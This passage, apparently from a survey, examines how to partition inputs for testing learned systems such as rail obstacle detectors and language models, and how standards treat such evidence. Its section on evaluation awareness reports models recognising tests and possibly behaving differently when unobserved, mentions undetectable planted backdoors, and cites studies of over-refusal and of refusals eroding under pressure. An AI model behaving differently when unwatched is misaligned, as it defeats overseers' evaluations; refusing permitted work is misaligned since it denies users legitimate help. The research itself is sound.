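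Requiring all six channels to agree that the track is clear also makes false alarms more common. If each channel independently reported an obstacle on 2 per cent of images of a clear track, at least one of the six would do so on 11 per cent. Peleska and colleagues therefore suggest that, with better channels, agreement between two out of three modules might be enough.

The assumed error rate of 4 per cent, based on published results for image recognition, matters little. Even if every channel overlooked 10 per cent of obstacles, the calculated rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still within the limit. The favourable result therefore depends mainly on the channels failing independently.

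Independence fails if some obstacles are harder than others for all channels to detect. Suppose 5 per cent of obstacles are hard, perhaps because they are small and grey, and each channel overlooks 80 per cent of these but none of the rest. Each channel still overlooks 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 per cent overall. All six overlook the same obstacle with probability 0.05 × 0.8⁶ = 0.013, even if their errors on each hard obstacle are independent. The train then overlooks an obstacle about once in 900 hours, which is more than 10,000 times the tolerable rate. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect in 1985 for programs written by separate teams for the same task. Multiplying the average failure rates is safe only if the failure rate is about the same for all obstacles, which is the uniformity hypothesis applied to the entire set of obstacles as a single region.

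Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that the channels' independence needs evidence. The channels have separate processors, power supplies and wiring, and the researchers expect at least one channel to detect when fog, snow or a sandstorm spoils the images. To check that the two channels of a module do not evaluate images in a similar way, they propose identifying the pixels essential to each channel's answer, then using a chi-squared test, a standard test for association, to see whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

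This test measures whether two detectors rely on related pixels, not whether their errors are related. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, even if their errors are unrelated. Detectors that rely on different pixels can still both fail in poor light.

A more direct test would count the obstacles that both channels miss. If the channels fail independently, both should miss the obstacle in 16 of 10,000 obstacle images, so a much higher count would soon be noticeable. Confirming the result for the complete system takes far more work. To stay within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour with two obstacles a day, the six channels may all miss at most about one obstacle in 830,000. By the 3/n rule, confirming this takes 2.5 million obstacle images without a single case where all six channels fail. That is more than five times as many images as in the example by Peleska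 and colleagues, and six cameras have to record each obstacle at the same time.

### Small cells around known inputs

The regions so far have been kinds of scene or large sets of images. In 2021, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed a reliability assessment that uses much smaller regions, called cells. Each cell is so small that all realistic images in it should have the same correct label, so a person has to judge only one of them. They base this on the observation that in common image collections, images with different labels are always at least a certain distance apart.

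For each cell, a program estimates a weight and a failure rate. It bases the weight on how densely images from real use lie around the cell. To estimate the failure rate, it generates many slightly altered copies of an image in the cell and runs the network on them. The sum of weight times failure rate over all cells is again the stratified estimate of the system's failure rate. For instance, a cell with a weight of 0.001 where the network mislabels 5 per cent of the copies adds 0.00005 to the estimate.

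An ordinary test would probably record a pass in this cell, because the original image is likely to be among the 95 per cent that the network labels correctly. The cell method also counts the failures nearby. It combines two kinds of evidence that are inadequate alone, since a robustness test does not show how often an input occurs and an ordinary test does not show how close the network came to failing. The correct label must be the same throughout each cell, but the network's behaviour need not be.

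With images there are again too many cells to examine them all, so the program examines a sample and infers the rest. Estimates of how densely images are distributed are also unreliable when each image has hundreds of pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore use another trained network to compress images to a few numbers before estimating the weights, so the assessment depends on how well that network represents the images. The altered copies are also a weakness, because real images differ in viewpoint and light as well. A low failure rate among the copies is therefore only indirect evidence of the failure rate on images the camera will record.

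## Applying the idea to language models and agents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts how the text continues. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many meaningful ones to test. If 20 words in a request can each be replaced by either of two synonyms, that request alone has 3^20 wordings, or about 3.5 billion.

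The same input can also produce different outputs. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program that runs it usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. A prompt (the text given to the model) may therefore pass a test once and fail it the next time. Unless the operator switches off this randomness, each prompt has a failure rate rather than a fixed pass or fail result, and only the probabilistic form of the uniformity hypothesis applies.

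An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the results before acting again. Its situation includes files, the state of its tools and everything said earlier. Following the instruction "Delete the old folder" may be harmless if a backup exists but disastrous otherwise. In this section, the learned state space is the set of inputs for single prompts and the set of situations for conversations and agents. Some methods group these inputs or situations by the model's internal states.

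### Different wordings of one request

The set of all wordings of one request is a natural candidate for an equivalence class. But "means nearly the same", like closeness of outputs, is not transitive, so testers have to fix the intended meaning first and compare every wording with it.

Several studies from 2024 found large differences within such sets. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews these studies. In one, which covered 20 models, 39 tasks and over 6.5 million test instances, paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38 per cent with the worst prompt and 45.48 percentage points more with the best. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites an earlier result in which formatting alone shifted performance by up to 76 points on some tasks.

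Some of this variation comes from scoring. A program that checks for "4" may mark "the answer is four" as wrong, although the two outputs should get the same verdict. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, scores varied much less between templates and the models' ranking was more stable.

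This is good evidence that the older figures overstate the problem for newer models. It is weaker evidence that wordings are equivalent, because a benchmark score is an average. If a model fails ten questions under one wording and ten different questions under another, the two scores are equal but 20 verdicts differ. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable under changes of style. This is partly expected, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary.

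Safety verdicts often depend on whether the model refuses. Benchmarks of excessive caution usually test each prompt separately, so they measure how often a model refuses harmless requests but not whether a small rewording changes its decision. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests for such changes using groups of paraphrases that share an intent, which is the same procedure as in believed equivalence.

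### Topics in a risk taxonomy

Safety testers more often group prompts by topic, but a topic does not determine which answer is acceptable. The benchmark in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), for example, has 11 broad categories, 34 narrower ones and 84 labels at the lowest level. It contains 3,489 prompts, or about 42 per label. Each label has a definition and principles that separate dangerous answers from permitted ones, but every prompt also has its own marking guide.

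Such taxonomies do reveal differences between topics. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. Many models scored below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated industries, while nearly all scored above 0.75 on non-consensual nudity.

The same benchmark also shows that scores can vary with the choice of prompt within a topic. It includes new prompts for an existing taxonomy, and the English ones were compared with the 2024 originals using the same judge. Scores were an average of 0.06 lower on the new prompts across 14 models, with drops of 0.20 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.19 for Kimi K2. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets, so the test detected no variation in their behaviour.

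Uniform refusal is only desirable if every prompt in the region should be refused. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research, where some requests are dangerous and others are ordinary science. It used Youden's J, here the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses minus the share of legitimate ones that it refuses. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but a J close to zero, so it hardly distinguished between the two kinds. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J. "Biological research" is therefore too coarse a region, however consistently a model behaves in it, because the correct response differs between requests within the topic.

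Taxonomies are also hard to make complete. Adding a category for everything else makes a partition formally complete, but the cases in that category may have nothing in common. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested Chinese-language prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers in seven top-level categories. The average rate of unsafe answers was highest in the category "Other", at 23.59 per cent. Illegal activities had the lowest rate, at 18.27 per cent, but the most answers that a user could readily act on.

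### Coverage and features inside the model

Testers who can see a model's internal activity can try using it to group inputs, as others did with image networks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, applied seven coverage criteria to five transformer language models on four tasks. They first tested whether inputs that cause errors activate parts of the model that other inputs do not. Such inputs added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with random noise, so most of the added coverage came from the inputs being new rather than from their causing errors.

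The criteria were better at measuring variety. Coverage rose with the diversity of the test suite in 26 of 33 configurations, and with the range of categories it included in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples (an increase of 4.56 per cent according to the paper's abstract, but 3.35 per cent according to its introduction). As with image networks, coverage therefore indicates how varied the tests are, but does not show that the model behaves uniformly within each region.

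A newer method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form, so they are more promising categories than single units.

Features overlap, though, so they do not form a partition by themselves. If each token activates 50 of 16,384 features, there are about 10^146 possible combinations. Activating every feature at least once is much easier. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports that at most about 16,000 prompts activated over 99 per cent of the features in several dictionaries for a model's first layer, with lower shares in deeper layers. This resembles neuron coverage, where a complete score does not measure which combinations were tested.

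The dictionary also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features strictly matched those in the 500-million-token dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Dictionaries could often reproduce the model's internal values well long before their features settled. Two testers could therefore divide the same model's inputs differently, even if both their dictionaries fit it well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that the method does not reliably recover concepts that are rare in the training data. Testers are also most likely to have missed rare situations.

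### What happened earlier in the conversation

All these groupings treat a request as a single input, but in a conversation the answer to the same request can depend on what came before. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that had refused a dangerous request carried it out under continued pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76 per cent of the adversarial runs, and in 8 per cent of those it later carried out the request. That share was at most 10 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 47 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60 per cent for Mistral Large 3.

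Whether a model sticks to a refusal can also depend on the setting. *SayDo* (2026) presented the same hazards in chat and in tasks where the model controls a robot step by step. After first declining, models gave way to pushback in 10 per cent of the chat episodes and 22 per cent of the robot episodes. Usually a simple reassurance was enough. The GPT models never gave way in 1,131 episodes with pushback, so not all language models have this weakness. For some of the other models, testing refusals in chat is a poor substitute for testing them on the robot.

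*AURA-Eval* (2026) distinguished cases by whether the agent has a safe way to complete its task, which a list of topics would miss. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 5.4 to 7.4 per cent of cases with a safe way and in 26.8 to 40.0 per cent of those without one. All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way, and the difference also appeared in 408 matched pairs of cases. The distinction is therefore a good candidate for refining the equivalence classes, although neither group is uniform.

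### When two histories are equivalent

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, gives an exact criterion for deciding which parts of a history matter. Two sequences are equivalent if every continuation is valid after both or after neither. In chess, two openings allow the same continuations if they reach the same position, with the same player to move and the same special rights (such as castling). This criterion underlies the extraction of automata from recurrent networks.

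*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a test for transformers. The paper first showed why checking only the next step is inadequate. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, any column with space is a legal move. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random cannot tell one position from another, but it makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

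The researchers test compression by taking two histories that lead to the same state and checking whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. They test distinction by taking two histories that lead to different states and checking whether the model finds the continuations that are valid after only one of them. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each step a probability above a threshold, normally 1 per cent.

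In one study, researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The map has 4,580 intersections. Each state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million equivalence classes, all known in advance. One model learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths on maps with altered distances, and one from random walks.

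| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, altered distances | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 in the last two columns. The shortest-path model almost always chose legal turns but accepted the same continuations for only one pair of equivalent histories in ten. This also affected its routes. Without detours, 99 per cent were valid, but only 6 per cent were valid when the researchers gave each turn a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The random-walk model was much more robust, but its share of valid routes fell to about half when the replacement probability was 75 per cent.

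Vafa and colleagues found similar differences with the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board, while a model trained on artificial games did well. They then gave large language models puzzles about seating three people. There are only six seating orders, so the clues can leave at most 63 different sets of possibilities. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression, and the best of the eight models reached 0.53. A capable model may therefore fail to treat equivalent clues alike, even when the set of classes is small and fully known.

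### What later work found inside the taxi model

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*, where they examined the internal states of the random-walk model. They could read the taxi's current intersection from these states with high accuracy. When they changed the encoded position to one next to the destination, the model's next move usually fitted the new position.

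They also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, both internal states indicated the correct shared intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. On long, unusual rides, the signal for the current position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can interfere and produce an illegal turn. Many of these mix-ups cause no immediate error because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found a related tendency in Othello models to group boards by their legal next moves instead of by the full position.

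This is strong evidence against the original conclusion about whether the model has a map. But grouping histories by the intersection encoded in the model would still not produce valid equivalence classes, because both routes of each failing pair would fall in one region although the model treats their continuations differently. The analysis suggests that testers could create a separate region for states in which the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, where the position signal became sharply weaker. Such states made up 0.1 per cent of the training distribution but 5.4 per cent in the test that produced the distorted map.

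Training can also bring a model closer to the true classes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changed the training objective and reached a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi data. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a transformer wrote out intermediate steps while tracking a changing state. Histories that led to the same state activated almost the same units, while histories that led to different states activated different ones. Both results come from tasks with a known automaton, but nobody has one for open conversation, where it is often unclear which continuations are valid.

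### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

If researchers understand how a model computes its answer, they may be able to prove something about all inputs without running the model on each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that read four integers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

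The models give each number a weight and copy the numbers with the most weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 10, 50, 30, 20, the number 50 gets tens of billions of times as much weight as 30. Inputs are difficult when other numbers are close to the largest. If the other three numbers are all 49, the 50 gets only about 53 per cent of the weight.

This shortens the case analysis. The researchers call a sequence pure if it contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Each pure relative of the sequence 10, 50, 30, 20 consists of the numbers 50, 20 and at most one of 10 and 30. If the model is right on all these relatives under the worst assumptions about order, it is also right on the original. Checking fewer than 90,000 combinations of values therefore covers all 16.8 million inputs.

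| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.92% |
| Check pure sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The figures are averages over the 151 models. The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is shorter still but proves much less. The explanation of the mechanism leaves out small, irregular effects, and a proof must assume that these always combine in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues say the main difficulty is that such errors accumulate.

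Progress towards larger models has been limited. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) notes that people had to write earlier proofs by hand for each model and task, and outlines how to construct them automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave informative bounds within single layers, but the errors were too large for any useful bound on the whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the network verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that a small part of a network reproduces the whole network's behaviour over a range of inputs, so the method only works on networks small enough for such verifiers to handle.

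Compact proofs also need a specification as exact as "return the largest number", which "give honest and harmless advice" is not.

### Models that recognise a test

A tester can assume that the train speed monitor reacts to 125 km/h the same way in the laboratory and on the track. A language model, however, may detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, a test prompt and a real user's request for the same thing do not belong to the same class.

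*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if a transcript came from an evaluation or from real use, using 746 transcripts. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 means guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Small differences mean little, because the scores depend on the questions asked and on which model wrote the real transcripts.

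In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used their access to actual traffic to compare standard tests of GPT-5.2 with its conversations in ChatGPT.

| Measurement for GPT-5.2 | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked directly | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
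| Reasoning about how others oversee or grade it | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The first row covers tests of both ability and alignment. The other two cover only alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception or cheating. The model often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. If a model were equally good at telling tests from real conversations, and misbehaved whenever it classified a conversation as real, it would misbehave in about 95 per cent of real conversations and at most 1.1 per cent of tests.

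A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models complied noticeably more or less often when they had reason to think they were being tested, and another in which models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their behaviour. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by altering its internal states. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. The effect of test awareness therefore seems to depend on the model and the scenario, and testers cannot assume that there is none.

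Developers also cannot conclude that a model is unaware of being tested because it does not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models separated tests from real use internally, yet more than 93.9 per cent of their answers contained no sign of this. Developers may also see only a summary of the reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness in 5.1 per cent of the full reasoning texts and 2.6 per cent of the summaries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model mentioned being tested at similar rates in safety evaluations and in ordinary use, except on attempts to bypass its safeguards. It also acknowledges that silence does not prove a lack of awareness.

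More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues take the beginnings of real conversations with an older model and let the new model write the next reply. With this method, all three rates in the table were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The method also samples situations roughly in proportion to how often they occur, so nobody has to build an operational profile by hand. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly with those observed later. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted.

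Realistic simulations are harder to build for agents because they have to reproduce the files and services that the agents' tools use. With access to the original code and past tool results, Williams and colleagues produced runs that another model could hardly tell from real ones. However, some dangerous tasks will look like tests however realistic the simulation is. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that developers do not yet give models certain high-stakes work, so a model given such a task has reason to suspect an evaluation.

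Like any sample, real traffic also misses rare failures. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can deliberately hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will find.

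## Accepting a partition as evidence and keeping it valid

A developer seeking approval for a learned system presents a partition, results and a claim about what they show. The assessor, such as an aviation authority or an independent auditor, has to decide how much of the claim the results support and whether the claim will still hold after the next change to the system. In this section, "learned state space" means the set of inputs, except where a proof covers the situations a controller reaches over time.

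### What each claim has to show

| Claim about the regions | What the developer must show | Question that exposes the weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Proved uniform | A specification that captures the requirement, a proof for every region, and an argument that the regions cover the ODD | Which inputs that occur in service fall outside the conditions of the proof? |
| Uniform on the tests so far | Several tests per region with the same verdict, including tests meant to contradict the experts | How many regions contain enough tests for a disagreement to show up? |
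| Equal failure rate | Independent tests drawn from real use, an upper limit on the rate, and similar rates in subgroups | Does the rate stay the same if someone splits the region by a feature that played no part in defining it? |

A proof applies only to the numbers the network receives. If a radar reports an aircraft's bearing with a two-degree error, the proof covers the reported encounter, but the actual encounter may require a different advisory.

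Believed equivalence means only that the tests so far have given uniform results within each region, so one test per region always satisfies it. For the claim about failure rates, an average can hide a bad subgroup. A region with a failure rate of 1 per cent may consist of nine tenths where the system never fails and one tenth where it fails 10 per cent of the time.

### "200 regions, all passed"

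Suppose the developer of an obstacle detector reports "200 regions, all passed". If the results come from a verifier, the assessor should ask how many regions it proved, refuted and left unsettled. Fairify, for example, left most regions unsettled. Some developers might count a region as passed because the verifier reached its time limit without finding a counterexample.

If the results come from tests, the number of tests per region matters far more than the number of regions. The table gives upper limits on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, assuming the tester draws tests independently from real use within each region and all of them pass.

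| Tests per region | Tests in total | Limit for one region chosen beforehand | Limit for all 200 regions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 95% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 26% | 56% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 3,000 | 600,000 | 0.10% | 0.28% |

The last column is higher because any of the 200 regions could be bad and pass by luck. With one test per region, the results put almost no limit on the failure rate of any particular region, but they do limit the average. If all regions are equally common, the detector fails on less than about 1.5 per cent of inputs overall.

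The assessor also needs the history of the partition. For example, a developer might start with 200 regions, find failures in ten, split each of those in two and remove the ten failing halves from the ODD. The developer could then report that all 200 remaining regions passed, but the system is safe only if the operator can recognise the ten excluded conditions. The tests that led to the splits cannot serve as independent evidence for the new regions. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, requires test data to be separate from the learning data and calls for evidence on all defined operating scenarios. Data used to refine a partition should likewise be separate from the data used to test it.

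A usable form of the claim might be that version 4.2 of the network passed 3,000 independent tests in each of 200 regions, that the failure rate is below 0.28 per cent in every region at 95 per cent confidence, and that 0.4 per cent of recorded scenes fell outside the tested regions.

### Standards for aircraft software and cars

DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, builds the uniformity hypothesis into its definition of an equivalence class. It requires testers to exercise numerical inputs with values from valid classes, boundary values and invalid values. Other evidence supports the hypothesis, because engineers also trace the code to requirements, derive tests from those requirements and measure which code the tests execute. If a programmer adds a branch that treats some speeds differently for no stated reason, a review or the coverage measurement will probably reveal it.

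Learned systems lack this second check. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, states that the low-level design produced by training cannot be traced directly to functional needs. A class taken from the requirements can therefore contain a boundary that no reviewer will find by reading the code.

Proved regions fit more easily into the existing framework. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal proofs to replace some tests. However, engineers must qualify a tool if they rely on its output without checking it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes the same principle for AI-based tools, with more qualification effort for higher risks. Even the best neural network verifiers have given wrong answers in competition, so a proof that a small separate program can check would be easier to accept than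 a result of "verified" with no proof.

For cars, the technical report ISO TR 4804 mentions equivalence classes as a way to avoid excessive testing. Cheng and Yan object that the report doesn't define these classes mathematically, and they make the same criticism of "micro-ODDs", which divide the permitted driving conditions more finely. Two manufacturers could therefore both report full coverage and mean different things by it. ISO replaced the report in 2025 with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083.

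ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a white lorry in snow. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test and correct the known hazardous scenarios, but for the unknown ones they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. A partition helps less with the unknown scenarios, because they may lie outside all regions or inside a region whose tests all passed. Developers therefore also need tests not aimed at any particular region, such as long drives on ordinary roads. The share of scenes that are alone in their region then estimates how much the other tests have missed.

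ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Gleirscher and colleagues note that the standard sets no numerical limits like those railway engineers attach to safety levels. An assessor could accept any of the three claims under this standard if the safety case deals with the weak assumption.

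### Are driverless freight trains certifiable today?

EN 50128 covers railway software and EN 50129 the safety of electronic signalling systems. (A successor to EN 50128, EN 50716, appeared in 2023.) Both assume that engineers can remove design errors by careful development. EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, because a worn component in one computer is little evidence of a fault in the next, whereas a design error affects every copy at once.

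A trained network's errors are of the second kind, because the same image produces the same mistake each time. Careful programming does not remove them, since they come from the training data and the learned weights. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the EN standards alone are not enough to certify their obstacle detector. They propose ANSI/UL 4600 because it allows a failure model to include errors left by imperfect learning.

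On this basis, Peleska and colleagues claim that driverless freight trains are "indeed certifiable today" if assessors use ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO 21448 in addition to the two rail standards. The supporting risk analysis makes the assumptions behind the hazard rate calculated earlier, above all that the six channels in the three modules fail independently and that the train runs at no more than 120 km/h. It also depends on these conditions:

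- An official limit for driverless operation, which the rail standards did not yet contain, turns out no stricter than one overlooked obstacle in 10 million hours. The researchers expected this.
- Developers build the hardware and the conventional software to the highest safety level, so the calculation can neglect design errors in them.
- The network passes the statistical tests on a large and representative collection of obstacle images.

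The claim is convincing as a statement about standards. The train's behaviour after a detection and its switch to a restricted mode after a sensor fault are conventional functions that engineers can specify and certify in the usual way, and ANSI/UL 4600 offers a route for the learned part. The claim is much less convincing as a prediction that a particular train would pass, because the error rates are assumptions and independence is hard to demonstrate. The risk analysis also cites a rule in EN 50129 to justify not detecting simultaneous faults in all three modules, but the researchers themselves say that the standard accepts redundancy only for random hardware faults, and the modules fail almost entirely through classification errors.

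Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026), a report from the EU's rail research partnership, describes a later trial in which, after initial debugging, a train ran without a driver for a full day on a test route. In several trials with buffer stops and other trains, it recognised the obstacle and consistently kept the required distance of 15 metres. Staff still had to enter the train's running number by hand, and the trial did not cover waking up and preparing the train. The results show that the functions work together, but a handful of encounters cannot confirm a rate of one failure in 10 million hours.

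### Aviation rules and testing guidance in 2026

Aviation authorities have not yet decided what evidence they will accept for a learned function. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. It applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft that extends its guidance to advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

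The questions EASA recommends to other authorities match several entries in the assessor's table. They include where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA does not prescribe one way to divide the domain.

SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft of August 2025 allowed only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and required training to end before the system enters service. The highest software level it covered was C, on aviation's scale from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments. Publication was planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*,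 still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. SAE International and EUROCAE also describe their approach as performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors. A model can then count as correct even though it fails on some inputs, so the claim that it is correct is about failure rates. Passing one test per region would be poor evidence for that claim.

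General guidance on testing is further along. TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) applies an established series of software testing standards to AI and bases the choice of techniques on risk. That series includes equivalence partitioning. A companion document on verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation, was a draft at the approval stage in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

### What survives retraining

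Developers retrain networks to correct failures, to add data or to fit a smaller processor. Regions defined by human categories, such as "night, rain, bend, cyclist", remain valid after retraining because they do not refer to any network, but the verdicts on them do not carry over to the new network. Suppose the old network misclassified 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one misclassifies 90. If only 50 images are misclassified by both, the new network has 40 new errors, and some may lie in regions that had always passed.

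Developers can run the old test images through the new network, and the labels people assigned remain correct. They have to remove any images they have since added to the training data. If they keep correcting the network until it passes the same tests, even images that were never used for training lose value as independent evidence, because the test results have influenced which version they chose.

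Retraining a network moves the regions defined by its structure. Suppose a unit is on if x + y > 1, and retraining raises the threshold to 1.1. The input x = 0.5, y = 0.55 then no longer turns the unit on, so it falls in a different linear region. For the rail detector, Gleirscher and colleagues recompute all equivalence classes after retraining and repeat the test runs. In the larger worked example, each retraining would require assigning all 450,000 images to classes again.

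A proof about a network's old weights does not by itself cover the new ones, but parts of the proof may remain useful for a system that acts over time. If a control envelope guarantees safety for any controller that meets a condition on single decisions, developers only need to check that condition for the new network. In a cell-by-cell analysis, the list of possible next cells for a given cell remains valid if the new network can choose only actions that the old one could choose there.

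### Transferring a proof

The network used earlier to explain splitting, y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), can also show how to reuse a proof. The verifier proved y ≤ 0.8 for x from 0 to 1 by computing an upper bound of 0.75. Suppose retraining changes the 0.5 to 0.52. This changes the output by at most 0.02, so the new output is at most 0.77. The property still holds, and no new search is needed.

If retraining changes the number to 0.56 instead, this argument gives an upper bound of only 0.81. The program can then recalculate the bounds for the three final regions of the old proof. Two still pass, but the region from 0.75 to 1 has an upper bound of 0.81. The program splits that region once more, and both halves pass with an upper bound of 0.685. If the number becomes 0.9, the input x = 0.9 gives an output of 0.9, so the property is false.

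In 2023, Shubham Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool based on this principle. It stores the splits of the old proof, drops those that hardly improved the bounds and begins the new proof with the rest. On slightly modified networks, it was on average 2.4 times as fast as a fresh proof for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. Their earlier tool, FANC, stores shapes that enclose the values in a middle layer. Once it has proved that every value in a shape leads to the right answer in the modified network, it can accept any input region whose values at that layer stay inside the shape, without analysing the later layers again. FANC made verification up to 4.1 times as fast.

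These gains are useful for a developer who rounds a network's weights or removes a few of them. They are less likely after training from scratch, because unit 17 of the new network may be unrelated to unit 17 of the old one. Splits on the inputs keep their meaning, but may no longer be in the right places for the new network.

### Monitors and backup systems

A system can still operate safely when some regions are unproved or have failed verification, provided it detects inputs from those regions. A runtime monitor checks each input and hands control to a simpler, trusted system when the input lies outside the accepted regions. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture.

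The handover has to begin early enough for the backup to succeed. If the monitor takes half a second to react, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres before it starts braking and about 56 more before it stops, so the handover has to begin at least 71 metres before the obstacle.

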